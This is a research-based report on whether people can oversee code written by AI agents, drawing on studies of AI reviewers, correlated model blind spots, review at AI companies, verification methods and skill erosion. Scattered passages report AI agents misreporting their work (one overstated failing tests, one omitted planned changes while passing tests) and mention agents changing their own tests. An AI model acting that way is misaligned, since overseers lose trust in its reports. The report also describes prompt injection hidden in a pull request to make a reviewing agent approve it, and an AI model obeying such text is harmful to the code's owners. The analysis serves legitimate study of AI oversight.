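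Reviewers still block changes. At the company with the doubling target, the merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%. But in Yu and colleagues' data, the share of reviews in which reviewers requested changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%, as they gained experience. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI review and approve some changes without a person seeing them.

By this standard, human review of agents' code still provides oversight of faults that are visible or fail a test. It provides oversight of faults that pass the tests only when the reviewer knows the system well and thinks of the right thing to check. People seem able to review only a roughly fixed number of changes this closely, so oversight depends heavily on whether they choose the changes that need it. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes those were.

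## Handing review to machines, and other ways to check

If people can closely review only a roughly fixed number of changes, firms can hand the rest to machines, as they did with writing code. The task-based model predicts that they will, once an AI reviewer costs less than a person. Most firms already use AI reviewers, usually alongside people. In *The End of Code Review*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues that firms should stop requiring a human reviewer.

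### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. They can look for defects and security holes, enforce a consistent style and explain code. A human reviewer usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the complete files, the tests and the history of every function the change touches.

He thinks having people review code written by agents is a dead end. Reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so the review gives false assurance, and the queue grows as agents get faster. He also argues that human review is no longer worth its cost, because fewer defects are left for people to find as AI reviewers catch more of them.

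Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. An independent agent would review everything else, and a person would see at most a summary of what the agents had agreed on.

His description of human review fits much of the evidence but goes too far. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden defects but found some. He also says review takes 10% to 15% of working hours and cites the Google study for this, but the 3.2 hours a week in Google's logs are only 8% of a 40-hour week.

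The evidence that agents review better than humans is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that counts an issue as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests. Stricter tests later rejected 18.6% of the solutions that had passed. Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research. He says that until it exists, claims that either is better rest on indirect evidence, so his own main claim does too.

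The argument about cost also depends on which faults each reviewer misses. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 55 of 100 faulty changes and a person would catch 40. If the AI has already caught those 40, the person adds nothing. If the two catch faults independently, the person finds 18 of the 45 that the AI missed. A person who knows how the warehouse works may well notice different faults from an agent that knows only the code.

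Monperrus answers several objections. He says that reviewing individual changes does little to protect a system's architecture, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews do this better, which seems right. He answers the objection about accountability by pointing out that automated tools already block or release software without a named person answering for each decision. But those tools mostly apply rules that somebody chose, while an AI reviewer makes judgements that nobody specified. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that no known defence fully prevents this.

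### Why a second AI may not be an independent check

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. They add AI to their formula for the cost of checking a task:

c_H*(i) = min [ w × t(i) / S , ξ / K_C ]

The first term is the cost of a human check, as before. The second is the cost of an AI check, which falls as computing power, K_C, grows (ξ is a constant). Firms use whichever is cheaper, so more and more tasks seem affordable to check. But if the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it fail in the same ways, mistakes get through even though the measured share of checked work looks good. This argument is theoretical, with no data on how often this happens.

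*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains the statistics behind the objection. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults independently, together they miss only 16%. If they tend to miss the same faults, together they miss close to 40%, and the second review adds almost nothing. Models from the same family have similar designs and training data, so their mistakes may well overlap.

Two reviewers can also miss the same fault because they lack the same information. Suppose a reviewing agent sees code that starts the one-hour cancellation period when the payment arrives, and tests that expect the same. Without the original issue, the agent can't check whether the period should start then. Switching to a model from another company can reduce shared flaws in reasoning, but it can't supply the missing requirement.

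Monperrus accepts that models may share blind spots and lists the problem as an open question. To address it, he proposes having several different models review a change and requiring them to agree.

### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong code

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 passed SWE-bench's tests, but stricter tests and the researchers' own checks showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers saw the issue and the code and could write and run their own tests, but did not see the stricter tests.

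| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct changes rejected | Cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% | under 1 cent |

More effort helped every model, though the result for Sonnet was less certain, and Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. At high effort, the models accepted similar shares of wrong changes, but Haiku cost about a fifteenth as much as Opus.

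A reviewer like this is useful but misses many faults. If 17% of incoming changes are wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, review by Opus at medium effort would reduce the share of wrong changes among those accepted to 9%.

The models often identified a defect and approved the change anyway. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the feedback named the defect that made the change wrong. They may have misjudged how serious the defect was, or decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question.

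That decision may have been correct in many cases, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the issue may not require what the stricter test checks. The models at high effort still accepted between 35% and 48% of the other 23. The issue clearly stated the requirement for only six changes, and Opus accepted just one of them at medium or high effort. AI reviewers may be much better at enforcing a clear requirement than at inferring an unstated one, but six changes are too few to tell. Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also judged what the issues required.

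Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check every code submission. They concluded that none of the settings makes a strong barrier, a finding that does not favor the company's product.

AI reviewers can also reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and an AI reviewer rejects a fifth of the correct ones, a person has to sort through 190 false alarms to find at most 50 real faults.

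These results don't show whether AI reviewers are better than people, because the two studies used quite different tasks and defects. At high effort, the models in Shen and colleagues' study rejected about half of the wrong changes, while the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of hidden defects. Neither result suggests that a quick read by a person is safer than AI review for a routine change.

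### Whether models miss the same faults

Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether one company's models miss the same errors. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They accepted 21 of the same changes, compared with about 13 if their mistakes were independent. Requiring approval from both models would have let through only five fewer wrong changes than using Opus alone.

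Similar training could explain this overlap. But some faults are hard for any reviewer to find, and some of these changes were probably reasonable to accept, so the models would sometimes agree even without similar training. The study included no reviewers from other companies, so it can't separate these explanations.

Opus may also be more likely to miss errors when it has memorized the official fix. Django's official fixes are public, and Opus could often reproduce them from the issue alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes when it could reproduce the whole fix, and 31% when it could reproduce only part. It may have compared the change with the memorized fix and overlooked the differences, though the issues whose whole fix it could reproduce may also have been harder to review.

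There is even less evidence on models from different companies. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports one comparison in which an OpenAI reviewer and an Anthropic reviewer examined the same code, and each found problems the other missed. But only one could run the code, their budgets differed, and nobody repeated the test with the same model. Repetition matters because elsewhere in the study, two runs of the same design scored 15 and 20 out of 24. That variation also makes Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic look doubtful.

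GitHub's records can't settle the question either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the available data don't identify the models involved or which changes contained defects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that even in a controlled experiment, a reviewer's independence is hard to separate from its ability. A stronger model will usually find more faults even if it shares some blind spots with the code's author.

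Catalini and colleagues' objection is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how much it matters in practice. Using a different company's model as the reviewer is an easy precaution. Even then, two reviews that each miss half of all faults may together miss more than a quarter.

### Review at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are among the heaviest users of coding agents, so they face these problems early. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

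At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. After running it on past changes, Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a real improvement, but it would still have missed most of them. Anthropic presents the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude catches its own.

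Anthropic expects people to review code instead of writing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. The company says human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more recent figures showing that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the result. A person could do all of that without understanding the code. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who says the company is at a stage where automatic reviews protect the code and people manage by exception.

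*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Somebody was following the work in those cases, but may not have read the code. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, but gives no figures for code review.

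Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one produced. These are two people's remarks, not company policy, but they describe the arrangement that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

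### Other ways to check

People can check an agent's work without reading every line. Some methods check intent, while others check only conformity (whether the code does what a specification says).

| Method | What people still do | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | Read the plan and question its assumptions | Intent, but not whether the code follows the plan |
| Independent tests | Decide what should happen in each case | Conformity, and some misunderstandings of intent |
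| Machine-checked proofs | Write or read a formal specification | Conformity only |
| Review by risk | Choose and read the riskiest changes | Both, but only for changes that people read |
| Reviewable work packages | Read the evidence and decide | Mainly conformity to the assignment |
| Comprehension audits | Explain the work to an auditor | Whether people understand the work well enough to judge either |

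**Approving plans.** Many coding agents can draft a plan and wait for approval before writing code. In the cancellation example, the plan might say that the hour starts when the payment arrives, and a developer could correct that in seconds.

Developers often read plans as carelessly as they read code. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. A plan can also omit information the agent doesn't have. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded only in another team's wiki.

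Felder and colleagues then built a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on specific parts. Sixteen developers planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, they asked for corrections or additions to the required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7 in plan mode, and spent 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan instead of 8. Nearly all felt they understood the agent's intentions better with the tool, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly.

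Agents later carried out all the plans without supervision. Of the promises that developers had added to the plans, the researchers could check 51, and the agents kept 42 of those. One agent's code passed every test for its feature, although the agent had written only the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Approving a plan therefore doesn't remove the need to compare the result with it.

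**Independent tests.** Tests are a better check if whoever writes them works from the issue and hasn't seen the agent's code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research showing that AI models write less accurate tests when their prompt contains faulty code. A separate agent could write the tests before any code exists, and a person could then read the expected results. The tests would check the code against somebody's understanding of the issue, so they would catch the coding agent's misunderstanding only if that understanding is right.

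Someone also has to check the tests. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on agents to write and review the code. She recreated known failures to see whether the tests would catch them. Even so, several monitors confirmed steps in the backup process without checking that a usable backup existed. One report left out any check that returned no result, so if only 90 of 100 checks ran and all 90 passed, it would show 100%.

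**Machine-checked proofs.** A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only particular cases. The team writes a formal statement of what the program must do, for example that nobody can cancel an order more than 60 minutes after its start time. An agent supplies the program and a proof, and a separate program checks each step. Nobody has to read the proof, which is why Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs as easy to verify.

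People still have to understand the formal statement. If it defines the start time as the time the payment arrives, the proof will show that the program follows the wrong rule for every order. A proof also depends on its assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the payment service and the clock.

Compilers are a partial precedent. When it became impractical to inspect the machine code they produced, engineers turned to standard tests, proofs and eventually compilers that had been proved correct. Ferris and Bonilla, who draw this comparison, stress that it is limited because a coding agent has to infer what people want from incomplete instructions and may change its own tests.

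**Review by risk.** A team can reserve human review for changes that could do serious or irreversible damage. Such changes aren't always easy to recognise, but fixed rules can cover the obvious cases, for example by requiring a person to approve any change to payments, access rights or stored data.

AI reviewers could also refer changes to a person when they have concerns. In Shen and colleagues' study, the models rejected wrong changes in 205 reviews and, in another 163, accepted a wrong change despite raising a specific concern about how the code worked. Having a person check those 163 as well would have raised the share of wrong-change reviews that led to a rejection or a human check from 41% to 74%. The researchers did not count similar concerns about correct changes that the models accepted, so we don't know how much extra work this would create. If a person also checked a random sample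 of the remaining changes, the team would learn what its rules miss.

**Reviewable work packages.** A team can require agents to hand over evidence along with the code. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests with explicit contracts that set limits on the agent's work and listed the evidence it had to return. The tasks were small, and all 64 runs passed hidden tests, with or without a contract. Contracts raised the average rating for evidence from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5. With contracts, 93% of reports listed the changed files with reasons, up from 7%, and 80% stated known limitations, up from 0%. Work under contracts took 38% longer.

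The reviewers who gave these ratings were AI models, so the study doesn't show that people would review such packages faster or catch more faults. Agents can also get the evidence wrong. One reported that four tests had been failing when only two had. Better presentation may also make review worse. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, correct or not.

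**Comprehension audits.** Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of research or engineering at an AI company, then question the staff responsible at short notice, in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

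The meeting resembles the oral exam for a doctorate. Staff must explain the design, how the code behaves, how it can fail, and why they made the main decisions. They don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field understands. The team can divide this knowledge among its members, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important part. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work.

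Auditors would need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of the company's projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

It takes 17 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failing project if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only one in twenty would.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff about 150 hours. That may be reasonable for a company developing the most powerful AI systems, but it is far too much for ordinary product features. Staff might also study the code just before the meeting. To discourage this, the auditors would give little notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work.

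An audit of this kind could reveal that people had approved work they didn't understand, which approval records can't show. But it tests only part of what oversight requires. A developer could explain every part of the cancellation feature to an auditor and still not have thought of the parcels that had already left the warehouse.

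## Whether automating coding erodes the skills that review needs

Independent tests, formal proofs and comprehension audits all depend on people who can tell whether software is correct. Most of today's reviewers learned to do this by writing and fixing code, and agents now do much of that work. The task-based model leaves out any resulting loss of review skill, because it assumes that skill in one task doesn't depend on doing another. If skill in review does depend on coding, human review could weaken over the years even if agents wrote no more code than they do now.

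### Supervising work that people no longer do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machines and take over when something goes wrong. The operators then get little practice, but when they have to step in, the situation is unusual and needs more skill than routine work did. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it works.

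The problem can stay hidden for years. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge noted a concern that later operators would lack their skills. Code reviewers who learned to program before agents arrived are in much the same position as those former manual operators. In a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved.

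The comparison with code review is imperfect. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a reviewer can usually take an hour, run the code or ask a colleague, so a reviewer whose skills have faded has ways to compensate. But a hidden fault in a pull request doesn't set off an alarm, as a failing plant often does.

Bainbridge also distinguished an operator's lasting knowledge of how a plant behaves from an up-to-date sense of what it is doing. Operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. Developers can similarly lose both general skill, such as knowing how programs fail and how to trace a fault, and codebase knowledge, such as knowing which part of the shop's system tells the warehouse to pack an order. An experienced developer who joins a new team has general skill but no codebase knowledge, and can probably learn the codebase in months. General skill takes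 years to build, so its loss would be much harder to reverse.

### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues treat the ability to check work as a stock that people build up through practice and that wears away without it:

change in S per year = δ × E^γ × (T + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is human experience, which also appears in the formula for the cost of a check. E is time spent in education, T on routine work, and T_sim on simulated practice. σ, between 0 and 1, is the value of an hour of simulation compared with an hour of real work. γ, also between 0 and 1, is the importance of theory relative to practice. δ sets the overall speed of learning, and d is the share of experience lost each year. For a whole profession, d would include retirement as well as forgetting.

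This equation multiplies education by practice, so no amount of education helps if practice falls to zero. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop". Firms automate the routine work that used to train beginners, and years later too few people have the experience to check what the machines do.

The following path is only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for software. Suppose the stock starts at 100, loses 10% a year and gains 10 points a year, so it stays level. Developers practise for 8 hours a week, about as long as the Microsoft developers spent coding new features and debugging. If γ is 0.5 and education doesn't change, the equation becomes:

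S next year = 0.9 × S + 10 × √(weekly hours of practice / 8)

| Practice per week | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, as before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 95 | 80 | 67 | 56 |
| 2 hours, plus 4 simulated hours worth half as much | 97 | 88 | 81 | 74 |
| None | 90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |

If agents cut practice to 2 hours a week, the stock of skill falls by only 5% in the first year, which few studies could detect. After ten years it has fallen by a third, and a check costs about 50% more in Catalini and colleagues' formula. Simulation slows the fall, but if an hour of it is worth half an hour of real work, replacing the 6 lost hours of practice would take 12 hours a week, twice the time the agents saved. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create simulations that teach much better than ordinary work does, but their equation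 rules this out because σ, the value of simulation relative to real work, can't exceed 1.

A more important weakness is that the equation gives no experience for reviewing, although people do learn something from it. If developers learned a quarter as much from an hour of review as from an hour of coding, and spent the 6 freed hours on review, the stock would eventually settle at 66 instead of 50. How fast review skills erode therefore depends a good deal on how much people learn from reading code they didn't write.

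### Experiments on skill and understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers acquire a new general skill. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, 52 mostly junior engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them knew Python but not Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write correct code on request, and the others had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

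The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying for review. Participants without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers think fixing them taught these participants to debug.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

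| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
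| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The people who had the assistant write everything worked most like developers who hand a task to an agent, and they learned little about Trio.

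The participants were learning something new and took the quiz straight after the task, so these results don't show whether experienced developers forget what they already know.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied something closer to codebase knowledge. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered up to twelve questions about their own code. Finally, with only the chatbot to help, they all had to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button.

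The agent group built the first version faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually consider large. On the extension, the agent group had no significant advantage. Its members started from better code but understood it less, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, and those who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. Even those who reviewed file by file scored below the average for chatbot users. There were only seven of them, and they knew somewhat more about web programming beforehand, so this is weak evidence that people learn less from reading code than from writing it.

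The questions are also an imperfect test of the ability to review. Some were about which functions the code contained, which a reviewer can look up. The two groups didn't clearly differ on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which are closer to a reviewer's job, though Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy. The study therefore provides weaker evidence that agent users would review their code badly than that they remember less of it.

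In both groups, students who started with more general skill in web programming understood their code better. So a team that loses general skill would also find it harder to regain knowledge of its codebase. But with the agent, strong and weak students produced equally accurate first versions, so a manager who saw only finished work couldn't tell which of them would make good reviewers.

### What happens over longer periods

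Evidence covering more than a few hours is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among people who entered the main university contest after AI tools appeared, those who shifted more towards AI-like practice got better results without AI. Strong programmers may use AI to practise more while others use it to avoid practising, but other differences between the two groups could also explain the results.

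*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers about programming with and without AI. They reported no real change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. But with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger, read documentation or talked problems through with colleagues, and they more often lost track of what their code was for. These answers fit a loss of codebase knowledge better than a sharp drop in general practice.

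More experienced developers also tend to read AI-generated code more carefully. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of just over a hundred developers, about half of those with at least eight years' experience thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, compared with only 10% to 13% of less experienced developers. Long experience itself may produce this habit, rather than having learned to program without AI, since developers with five to seven years' experience also started before Copilot and few of them read every line.

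No study in this report measures how much skill working developers lose over several years of using agents. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while records of AI use cover many people but don't show what they learned. It concludes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

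### Fewer openings for young developers

The supply of reviewers also depends on who firms hire. An engineer who will review payment code in 2034 with eight years' experience needs to start their first job about now.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

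The 19% figure covers many occupations, including customer service, and the pattern looks much the same when computer jobs are excluded, so the figure isn't an estimate for developers. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) looked at software jobs directly in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*. After ChatGPT's release, US vacancies for junior developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers. Employers also began asking for more experience for jobs with the same titles.

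AI may not have caused all of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that employment in the exposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT, booming during the pandemic and declining in relative terms afterwards. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they account for how many graduates each occupation employs. Census survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points.

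However, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% after Claude Code came out in February 2025, while postings overall fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, so openings below that level grew too. Developer postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. It looks as though firms still want beginners but have shifted their demand towards experienced people.

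Even steady junior hiring might not preserve skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends the task-based model so that each novice acquires the skill of the expert they work with. If the best experts give routine tasks to machines, they need fewer novices, and some novices end up learning from weaker experts. Novices can't afford to pay for a better mentor, and the labour they used to offer instead is worth less once a machine can do it. The effect reverses if automation saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but data on which mentors juniors now work with are scarce.

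### Whether reviewers can manage with less coding practice

AI can also teach people to review. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated code containing deliberate bugs and reported practising how to read, trace and repair plausible programs. This resembles the simulator training that Bainbridge recommended for operators. It may work quickly, since programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more hidden defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. But Bainbridge warned that people cannot simulate faults they have not thought of, so training also has to teach general strategies.

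Students in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) said ChatGPT's explanations helped them understand why their code didn't work as expected. They also noticed that it could suggest wrong fixes when it lacked context about the wider system. An AI tutor may therefore be better at teaching general skills than knowledge of a particular codebase, at least if it has access to only part of the code.

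Motivation may be a bigger obstacle to learning than the quality of the teaching. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent even though they recognised that it left them with a weaker understanding. Developers with a deadline have even more reason to take the finished code and skip the explanation, so a firm that wants them to learn will probably have to set aside time for it.

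Future reviewers may also need different skills. The healthcare operator whom Ferris and Bonilla studied could not have written her platform, but she could try each feature and judge whether it did what the practice needed. Her checks covered 69 of 84 items from published security lists and health-privacy rules. Her methods failed mostly where she couldn't see the result directly. In the worst case, a monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a failure and repeatedly triggered repairs, which disrupted the business. Non-programmers can judge visible behaviour, but for hidden properties such as backups, somebody has to know what a passing check proves.

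This new kind of reviewer would need the skills that declined in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The quiz mainly tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. It gave little weight to remembering how to write a line of code, a skill that agents have made less important.

The most serious reply is that agents may improve faster than people's skills decline. Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 monthly changes are faulty and reviewers catch 40, so 60 get through. Ten years later, reviewers have lost a third of their ability and catch only 27% of faulty changes. If agents make half as many mistakes per change, about 37 faulty changes get through each month. If the team also submits three times as many changes, 110 get through. At that higher volume, the number falls to 22 if agents make a tenth of the original number of mistakes per change.

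METR's time horizons are doubling every few months, so a tenfold fall in mistakes over ten years seems quite possible. But the remaining faults may be harder to catch, because better agents will probably eliminate the easy ones first. Teams also need skilled reviewers to tell whether agents have improved. If agents still produced 100 faulty changes a month and reviewers caught 27 instead of 40, the team's records would show about a third fewer faults, as though the agents had got better. The team could check for this by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers find.
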